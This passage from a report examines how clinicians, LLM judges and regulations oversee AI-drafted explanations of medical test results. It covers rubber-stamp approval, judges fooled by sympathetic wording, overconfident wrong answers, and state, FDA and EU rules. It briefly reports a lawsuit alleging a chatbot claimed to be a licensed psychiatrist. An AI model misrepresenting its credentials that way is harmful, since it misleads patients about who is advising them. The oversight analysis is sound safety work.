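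Actors played each of 60 invented patients three times, speaking once with the chatbot, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to avoid giving advice. More experienced physicians then oversaw the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results. Another model scored the diagnoses.

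| | Chatbot | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseeing physician's decision rated appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

The chatbot did well, but the last row is a problem for any hospital that relies on physician approval. Overseeing physicians accepted 93% of the chatbot's messages, yet independent raters thought the physicians had made an appropriate decision in only half of the cases. The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in about 7% of the chatbot's cases and made them worse in 22%. Some of this may be disagreement about how to write a note, as Vedadi and colleagues suggest, but there is little evidence here that approval corrected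 much.

The chatbot can also give advice by mistake during the interview. The raters suspected this in 10% of its interviews but never considered it definite. People don't always agree on what counts as advice. Three raters who labelled replies from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them.

Overseeing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study. The comparison with clinicians was also somewhat unfair, because they had no training in interviewing patients by text without giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians' performance.

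*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. But the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care. Even with no serious failures in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be up to 3%.

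In diagnostic interviews, as in explanations of test results, a physician approves a message that a model has drafted. But an explanation starts from a finished report, which the patient often already has. When one of the actors asked whether it could be cancer, the chatbot answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. That is reasonable when nobody knows yet, but it would be little help to someone whose portal already shows the words "suspicious for malignancy". Google's definition of advice also includes a diagnosis based on test results, so a chatbot that followed it strictly would have to withhold most of what a patient wants to know about her scan.

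The interview may be the more useful part to copy. The chatbot asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. A hospital could have a chatbot ask the woman with the fracture about weakness, numbness and her bladder, then show the emergency physician her answers above the draft explanation. This would need testing first because the actors in Google's study weren't asking about a scan.

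### Letting another model choose what clinicians see

With automatic checking, one model writes the explanation and a second, often called an LLM judge, scores it using the source report and a scoring guide. The software releases explanations with good scores and sends the rest to a clinician.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of language models used as judges. In studies that compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Judges may favour long or fluent texts and the output of related models. They may also share the weaknesses of the model they check, and so sometimes miss its errors.

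A hospital that uses a judge as a filter needs to know what share of the clinically significant errors it flags. A judge can agree with experts on almost every text and still miss these errors. If nine of 1,000 explanations contain one, a judge that passes every text agrees with a perfect expert 99.1% of the time but misses all nine.

AI judges can miss dangerous errors. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to score eleven models' answers to difficult medical scenarios, and people checked 760 of the scores. Most corrections concerned safety-critical cases such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 tended to score answers too highly when sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. An AI judge could likewise give a good score to a kindly written explanation that doesn't tell a patient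 when to come back.

A judge also needs information about the patient. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries and scored ChatGPT's replies with and without what the user had revealed earlier. The share of replies rated high-risk was 13 to 17 percentage points higher when the scoring included this information. A judge that is given only the scan report and the explanation couldn't take into account that the man with the lung nodule once had bowel cancer.

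Some systems could instead send a text to a clinician when the model seems unsure. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could cause serious harm. These high-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers. Two-thirds of them had a confidence of at least 80%, so a system that sent only answers below 80% for review would have missed them.

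Giving the models a short clinician-written text that supported the right answer cut high-risk errors to 2.6%, but the models' confidence was still above 80% in about 60% of the remaining errors. Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. In groups of three, all three models chose the same wrong answer to about 6% of the questions. These percentages may not carry over to explanations, which are different from multiple-choice questions, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the software will detect a doubtful text.

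Reviewers can't catch errors that the judge misses, because those texts go straight to patients. Suppose 1,000 explanations contain nine significant errors, and the judge sends clinicians 100 texts that include 80% of the errors. On average, 7.2 errors reach a reviewer and 1.8 reach patients without review.

| Arrangement | Texts reviewed | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review everything and catch 35% of the errors | 1,000 | 5.9 |
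| Clinicians review flagged texts and catch 35% of the errors in them | 100 | 6.5 |
| Clinicians review flagged texts and catch 60% | 100 | 4.7 |
| Clinicians review flagged texts and catch all of them | 100 | 1.8 |

In this example, the filter is safer than universal review if clinicians catch more than 44% of the errors in the flagged texts. They might, because they have a tenth of the reading to do and about one flagged text in 14 contains a significant error. But in the simulation with the four dangerous drafts, more than one draft in five was faulty, and physicians still caught only about a third. The 80% figure is an assumption, and a hospital would have to measure it for its own judge.

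### Reading a sample afterwards

Hospitals can also check a random sample of the texts that patients have already received. The chance of finding at least one error is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ

Here, n is the number of texts in the sample. At an error rate of 0.9%, clinicians have to read about 330 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one significant error. Rarer errors need far larger samples. The last column shows how long reading each sample would take at 20 texts a day, roughly what Hartford planned.

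| Error rate | Texts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one error | Time at 20 texts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 332 | 17 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

These figures assume that the clinician recognises every error. If clinicians miss 65% of them, they need to read about 950 texts instead of 332. Finding one error also gives little information about the rate. A sample of 332 texts contains three errors on average, or six if the rate doubles. But even if the rate hasn't changed, about one sample in 12 will contain six or more by chance, so the hospital could take months to be sure that an update had made its tool worse.

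When a filter lets few errors through, clinicians have to read many of the passed texts to find one. In the earlier example, the judge passed 900 texts with 1.8 errors among them, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, clinicians would have to read about 1,500 passed texts for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Random samples are therefore a poor way to find rare, severe errors, such as an explanation that omits signs of pressure on the spinal cord. It is better to sample heavily where such errors are likely or would do most harm, for example among reports of spinal fractures and reports that a senior radiologist has changed. Wind and colleagues' results support this approach. When the models had no reference text, the 15 most dangerous of the 200 questions accounted for between a third and three-fifths of all high-risk errors. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because nobody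 can predict every kind of mistake.

The hospital can also look directly for harm by giving patients an easy way to report a confusing text and by checking what patients had read before they returned to the emergency department. Laurah Turner, a dean for AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, asked Palmer whether patients can report a problem when a chatbot underestimates their symptoms and the automatic reviewer misses the error.

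An audit within minutes may still help the patient who received the text. Vedadi and colleagues report that the telehealth company Alan requires a general practitioner to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The doctor can correct a reply or take over the conversation. The short deadline gives patients less time to act on a mistake, but doctors must be on duty whenever the chatbot is available.

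### The case for speed and the case for review

One argument for faster access is that patients who have the source report can show it to a public chatbot instead of waiting for an approved explanation. In a March 2026 poll cited by the American Hospital Association, about 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about their health. Girish Nadkarni, Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, told Palmer that a hospital's own chatbot is "structurally safer" than one that has no way to get the patient an appointment. Clinician review is also slow and misses many errors, so a patient may wait days for a text that is only somewhat safer.

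Some recent models perform well when they have the patient's record. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots on simulated patients, clinical safety pass rates ranged from 56% to 99%. The strongest systems detected risks in the record. For example, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, to a patient with asthma.

That range also supports the other side, because patients can't tell whether their hospital chose one of the better systems. Newer models aren't automatically safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that the share of high-risk replies rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although people may have asked the newer models harder questions. Patients will probably trust a chatbot more if it carries their hospital's name, which makes its mistakes more dangerous. Rodman points out that a system that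 is right 95% of the time can still fail in the extreme cases where being right matters most.

The case for answering without waiting for review is strongest for texts that define terms and restate a harmless finding. The patient benefits straight away, and a small mistake is unlikely to change what she does. The case is much weaker for advice about treatment or urgency, because she could act on a wrong answer within minutes. This is a reason to match the amount of review to the result.

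### Matching the review to the result

In a risk-tiered scheme, the review rule for each explanation depends on how serious the result is. The scheme proposed here combines the arrangements above, and no hospital appears to have tested all of it.

| Result | What happens to the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The patient gets it at once, and clinicians audit a sample | Indirect. Serious errors were rare in two studies of GPT-3.5, but neither tested this rule |
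| Minor abnormality | The patient gets a plain description once a second model has checked it. The ordering clinician approves any advice or reassurance | Mixed. LLM judges often agree with experts but can miss a missing safety step |
| New serious diagnosis | A clinician speaks to the patient, then approves the text | Mostly professional opinion. Many patients want such results at once |
| Emergency | A clinician contacts the patient immediately, and the text waits | Tests show that chatbots can miss emergencies, but nobody seems to have tested the rule itself |

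The rules apply only to the explanation, so a clinician who wants to break bad news in person may have to do it before the source report reaches the portal.

The scheme depends on sorting the results correctly. If a serious result is put in the wrong tier, its explanation would reach the patient without a clinician reading it, just like an error that an LLM judge misses. The software should sort by the source report, because an explanation that leaves out a tumour looks like an explanation of a normal scan. For blood tests, the hospital can set numerical limits. For scans, the radiologist could choose the tier when signing the report, which should take a few seconds. Anything unclear should go into the higher tier.

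Even when a system sorts a text correctly, an accurate statement such as "Your scan is normal" could persuade someone whose legs are getting weaker to stay at home. The emergency physician should therefore review explanations before emergency patients see them, whatever the tier.

A hospital could test the scheme safely by assigning tiers for a few months while clinicians still approve every text. Independent clinicians would read the drafts in the lowest tier and count the significant errors. If they found none in 1,000 drafts, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, and the hospital could decide whether that was low enough to release such texts without approval.

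## What law and professional rules require of the reviewer

No U.S. federal law appears to require a clinician to approve an AI-written explanation before a patient reads it. Some states require a notice that AI wrote the text, and some require clinicians to review certain AI-written records. Outside psychotherapy, these laws rarely specify which clinician should do the review.

### California's notice, and how review removes it

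California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies more directly to AI-written explanations of test results than most state laws do. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages "pertaining to patient clinical information". According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear prominently at the start of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the beginning and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills need no notice.

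Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to an August analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024), which regulates the state's doctors. Because the exemption covers both the notice and the contact instructions, the woman with the fractured vertebra could receive a reviewed explanation with no phone number on it. Her hospital should include one anyway, because she will need to call if her legs become weak after the physician's review.

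The statute leaves most practical questions about the review open.

| Question | Answer in AB 3030 |
|---|---|
| Which profession? | Anyone with a licence or certificate under the state's healing arts laws, which cover nurses, dentists and pharmacists as well as doctors |
| Which specialty? | Not specified |
| Must the reviewer know the patient or open the source report? | Not specified |
| How careful must the review be? | "Read and reviewed", with no definition |
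| When must it happen? | Not specified |
| Must the hospital keep a record of it? | Not specified |

On a literal reading, a dentist could review the explanation of a spinal fracture and the hospital could leave out the notice.

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), interprets the exemption as covering only messages reviewed before they are sent. The statute doesn't contain those words, but the interpretation is sensible because a hospital has to ensure that the notice is in the message, and a review the next day can't add it to something the patient has already read. Hospitals that check only a sample of messages after sending them should therefore put the notice on every message.

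Whether the exemption encourages review depends on how much a hospital dislikes the notice. Adding a line of text takes almost no work, while reviewing every explanation takes many hours of clinicians' time, so a hospital that considers only the workload will add the notice and skip the review. A hospital that thinks the notice puts patients off has a reason to arrange reviews, but not to make them thorough, because a ten-second glance exempts it from the notice just as a careful comparison with the source report does. Approving a text unread would not qualify, but without a record it would be hard to prove that the reviewer had not read it.

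The exemption therefore probably encourages quick reviews more than careful ones, although nobody seems to have measured its effect. A quick review may also leave the patient worse off than no review, because she loses the notice that AI wrote the text and gains little protection from its mistakes. Legislators could fix this by requiring the notice in every case and letting the hospital add the reviewer's name.

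State licensing authorities enforce AB 3030 against hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards enforce it against physicians. The law has no separate penalty for a reviewer who reads a text and misses an error.

### California's 2026 law on clinical judgement

A second California law, AB 1979, passed on 30 September 2026 and should take effect in January 2027, like most of the state's new laws. It requires hospitals and medical practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI "independently perform any clinical function" that legally requires a licence.

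The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature, as the versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show. An early version would have banned AI from any activity requiring professional judgement. A later one would have required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving a clinical decision based on AI output. The final version only requires that the professional retain the ability to exercise that judgement. A hospital that gives its physicians an "edit" button and enough time to use it may comply even if a particular physician never uses it.

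The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists Epic among the opponents of the July version, while Kaiser Permanente and the California Radiological Society opposed it unless it was amended. Assemblymember Mia Bonta, the bill's author, acknowledged that having a human in the loop doesn't solve every problem. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a biased model assisted them.

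It is uncertain how AB 1979 applies to explanations. Its definition of decision support excludes patient education, as long as the work doesn't require a licence. It also exempts automated communication that involves no professional judgement, such as telling patients that their records have changed or helping them find information they ask for. Defining "compression fracture" would probably fall within these exceptions, but telling a patient "You don't need an operation" probably wouldn't, because deciding on treatment is a doctor's job. The Medical Board of California takes the view that AI may not diagnose or treat patients, but that physicians may use it as a tool if they meet the usual standard of care.

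A hospital that wants to release some explanations without approval would therefore be safest if it limited them to definitions and restated findings. This limit is consistent with the medical argument for reviewing advice more strictly than descriptions.

### Other states' laws

According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), which came out before AB 1979 passed, legislators in 27 states had introduced 46 bills in 2026 on AI in healthcare settings, and six states had enacted seven of them. The table compares AB 3030 with some of the laws from 2025 and 2026.

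| Law | What a clinician must review | Can review replace telling the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Nothing, if the message carries the notice | Yes |
| Texas, SB 1188 (2025) | All records created with AI | No, patients must also learn of any diagnostic use |
| Rhode Island (2026) | AI-written documentation of a visit, for accuracy | No, patients must also learn that AI documents the visit |
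| Colorado and Maine (2026) | AI-written treatment plans in psychotherapy | No, and using AI to record sessions also requires consent |

Texas law requires practitioners to review AI-created records in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. It is unclear whether an explanation written for a patient counts as such a record, but a hospital that saves explanations in the chart would be wise to assume it does. Practitioners must also disclose diagnostic uses of AI, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, but the law doesn't specify how, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. Since January 2026, a separate Texas law has required providers to disclose clearly when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. They must normally do so when care begins, but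 AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* notes limited exceptions for emergencies, so a patient in an emergency department may learn about the AI later than a patient in a clinic.

The operative section of Rhode Island's law is a single 43-word sentence, according to *Rhode Island’s new AI and healthcare privacy law* (Medeiros and Ross, 2026). It covers only AI that documents visits, so an AI-written summary of an emergency visit might need review, while an explanation of the CT scan from the same visit probably wouldn't.

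Legislators have been more specific about psychotherapy. In Colorado and Maine, the licensed professional remains responsible for everything the AI produces and must review any AI-written treatment plan. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve the services. Texas also requires behaviour analysts to personally review AI-assisted treatment materials and record the verification in the client's file. These rules show that regulators can match the reviewer to the subject. A similar rule for spinal fractures would require someone who treats them to check any sentence about treatment.

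Human review is also becoming a common requirement for insurers. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 that forbid insurers to deny coverage solely on the basis of AI, without human review. In those states, a woman is entitled to human review if her insurer refuses to pay for an MRI scan, but not necessarily to human review of the text that explains the result.

### When the software is a medical device

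American device law depends partly on whether the software is for a clinician or a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and makers of some devices need its permission before selling them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out when software that supports clinical decisions is not a device. It has to meet four criteria:

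1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a radiologist's report or a potassium result.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

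An LLM that rewrites the woman's CT report can meet the first two criteria, but one that also examines the CT images can't. A chatbot that sends its advice directly to her fails the third, because she isn't a healthcare professional. It is a device only if it also has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some software it considers low-risk. A tool that only defines "vertebra" probably isn't a device, while one that tells her she can safely lift her shopping is more likely to be.

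The guidance includes an example similar to an AI-drafted explanation of test results. Software summarises a radiologist's findings for the patient's report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation, and a professional then reviews, revises and finalises the text. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such software. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm AGG, calls it "non-device", but the FDA lists it among the functions for which it is exercising enforcement discretion. The difference matters to a hospital because the FDA can change an enforcement policy more easily than Congress can change the definition of a device. The example also concerns a summary within the medical report, so it may not cover a separate letter to the patient.

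These rules are more restrictive for emergency departments. AGG notes that software intended to support time-critical decisions is still a device, and the FDA warns that clinicians may rely on software too much when they are short of time. For example, the FDA is willing not to regulate a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that advises a physician on whether the roofer with the burst fracture can stand up tonight could be a device even if the physician reviews its advice.

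The FDA's guidance doesn't cover how carefully a professional must review a particular text. It also doesn't distinguish between a radiologist, a surgeon and a nurse.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing a competent reviewer. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't list medical specialties, but a hospital would struggle to argue that someone who can't interpret an MRI report is competent to oversee explanations of one.

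Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale and systems for triaging emergency patients. A tool that only rewrites finished reports may be neither. Even for a high-risk system, the article requires effective oversight of the system, not a clinician's approval of every text, so some forms of review after release might be enough.

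EU legislators have also postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces this rule, but Naidu and colleagues found that its plans for regulating AI give limited guidance on tools that communicate with patients without diagnosing them. They concluded the same about the FDA's device framework and the EU Act.

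The closest NHS guidance concerns AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. In 2025, NHS England advised that scribes using generative AI to summarise a consultation are likely to be medical devices, and it expects clinicians to check the scribes' output. A hospital could reasonably treat AI-written explanations of test results the same way, though the guidance was meant for clinical notes. NHS safety standards also require a hospital that introduces such software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who supervises the tool's risks but doesn't have to read each text.

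### What professional bodies advise

Naidu and colleagues examined guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, the American College of Radiology and several regulators, and concluded that it supports using LLMs under supervision on a hospital's own systems. Their recommended process requires a clinician to check each explanation against the radiology report before the patient receives it. "Clinician" could mean the radiologist, the ordering physician or someone else.

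The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, adopted recommendations on AI in 2024. Under these recommendations, physicians are responsible for the care they provide with AI's help. A surgeon who approves an AI-written explanation is therefore responsible for what it says, but the recommendations don't require a surgeon to approve it.

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to decide who is responsible for AI, monitor its performance, train staff, report safety problems and tell patients when AI directly affects their care. Each hospital still has to decide which clinician reviews which text.

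Nursing unions have concentrated on protecting nurses' judgement. National Nurses United promoted AB 1979 together with AB 2575, a bill on healthcare workers' right to override AI. Neither bill assigns nurses to review explanations or bars them from doing so. In emergency medicine, no professional standard seems to specify who must approve an explanation when the specialist is absent. Sing and colleagues propose that a radiologist and a spine surgeon both proofread it, so this is a research team's recommendation rather than an established duty.

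### Who is liable if an approved explanation misleads a patient

No court appears to have decided a case about a clinician who approved an AI-written explanation that misled a patient. The likely outcome therefore depends on ordinary negligence law, which varies by state. The patient usually has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and injured her as a result. For doctors in California, the standard is the care that "reasonably careful and prudent physicians" would take in similar circumstances.

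Suppose the explanation for the woman with the fractured vertebra includes the sentence "You can return to your normal activities". The source report contains nothing about activity, but the emergency physician approves the explanation. She lifts a heavy box, the bone collapses further and she loses strength in one leg.

| Possible defendant | Her best argument | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician | He had examined her and approved advice that a careful doctor would have deleted | The bone would have collapsed anyway |
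| Radiologist | Her report was wrong, or she also approved the explanation | Her report was accurate, and she gave no advice about activity |
| Spine surgeon | He told the emergency physician by phone that the advice was safe | He never agreed to treat her, or the physician described the case wrongly |
| Hospital | It employed the physician, or gave him too little time to check the text | He was an independent contractor and was free to change the text |
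| Vendor | Its software added advice that wasn't in the report | Its instructions required a clinician to check every text |

The emergency physician is probably the most exposed to liability, because he knew the patient and approved the sentence. The radiologist's liability depends heavily on the hospital's approval rules. If she only wrote the source report, she has a strong defence. If she approved the whole explanation, she may have to justify advice on a subject she doesn't practise. Approving only the sentences that describe her findings would reduce that risk, provided the hospital records which sentences she checked.

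The vendor could argue that the physician's failure to correct the text was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the vendor's mistake and the injury. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) describes a California bill that would have barred developers of decision-support systems, and hospitals that deploy them, from making this argument. The bill would also have prevented hospitals from punishing workers who overrode the software, even if a patient came to harm. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill, and its *Bill Tracker* reports that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

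A vendor can still make this argument after the veto, but it isn't a strong one. Courts generally ask whether the later event was foreseeable, and research has shown that clinicians often miss errors in AI drafts. A vendor that knows this research would find it hard to claim that a missed error was unforeseeable. California law already stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so neither the hospital nor the vendor can put all the blame on the model.

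The software's records could become important evidence. If the log shows that the physician had a two-page explanation open for four seconds, the woman's lawyer would use that to argue that he never read the explanation, though a longer time wouldn't prove that he had. The log could also harm the hospital's case if the hospital left out the AB 3030 notice because someone had supposedly reviewed the text.

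Manatt Health found that none of the roughly 20 state bills on AI liability had passed by the time of its 2026 survey. A Missouri bill would have extended malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI, and a failed Louisiana bill would have held chatbot providers liable even if they had acted reasonably. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot service, for practising medicine without a licence, because one of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The state is seeking a court order, which doesn't require it to prove that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim when the survey appeared, and the case doesn't involve a clinician who approved the chatbot's text.

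### What a nurse may approve

A clinician's scope of practice is the set of tasks that their licence allows. In most American states, registered nurses may assess patients, teach them about their condition and explain a doctor's plan, but may not diagnose diseases or choose medical treatment independently. Nurse practitioners have wider powers, which vary by state.

A nurse's review can therefore satisfy AB 3030 even if the nurse has no authority to make the decision stated in the text. If a registered nurse reads and approves the sentence "Your fracture doesn't need surgery", the hospital can leave out the notice because a licensed provider has reviewed the message. But if no doctor has made that decision, the nurse may have exceeded her scope of practice by approving it. If the surgeon has already recorded the decision, the nurse is only checking that the explanation repeats it correctly.

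Using AI doesn't widen anyone's scope of practice. Texas law lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis only within the limits of their licence, and AB 1979 likewise refers to professionals "acting within their scope of practice". It also forbids hospitals to use AI to direct unlicensed staff in tasks that require a licence. A medical assistant may be able to give the woman an approved explanation, but shouldn't use a chatbot to answer when she asks whether she needs a brace.

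A registered nurse who reviews explanations can therefore approve definitions, restated findings, and instructions that a doctor has already recorded. The software should show the doctor's recorded plan beside the explanation, because otherwise the nurse can't tell which instructions are new.

### What to tell patients about the review

Patients generally accept AI-assisted communication when a clinician's oversight is explicit, according to Naidu and colleagues. A vague statement about the review can mislead them. For example, a patient who reads "reviewed by your care team" may assume that a spine surgeon agreed with the advice, even if a nurse checked only the spelling of her medicines.

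California's rules give patients little help here. They learn about the AI if nobody has reviewed the text, but they have no right under AB 3030 to learn who reviewed it or what that person checked. Hospitals can go further voluntarily. The statement should name the reviewer's role, say which part they checked and mention any relevant specialist who has not yet been involved. For the woman with the fracture, it might read:

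"A computer program wrote this explanation from your CT report. The emergency doctor who examined you checked it at 11:40 p.m. A spine surgeon has not yet advised on lifting or on whether you need a brace, so please avoid lifting until we call you tomorrow. If your legs become weak or you have trouble passing urine, come back at once. You can reach a nurse at this number all night."

The hospital should test the statement with patients before adopting it, by asking them what they think the emergency doctor checked and what the surgeon still has to decide.
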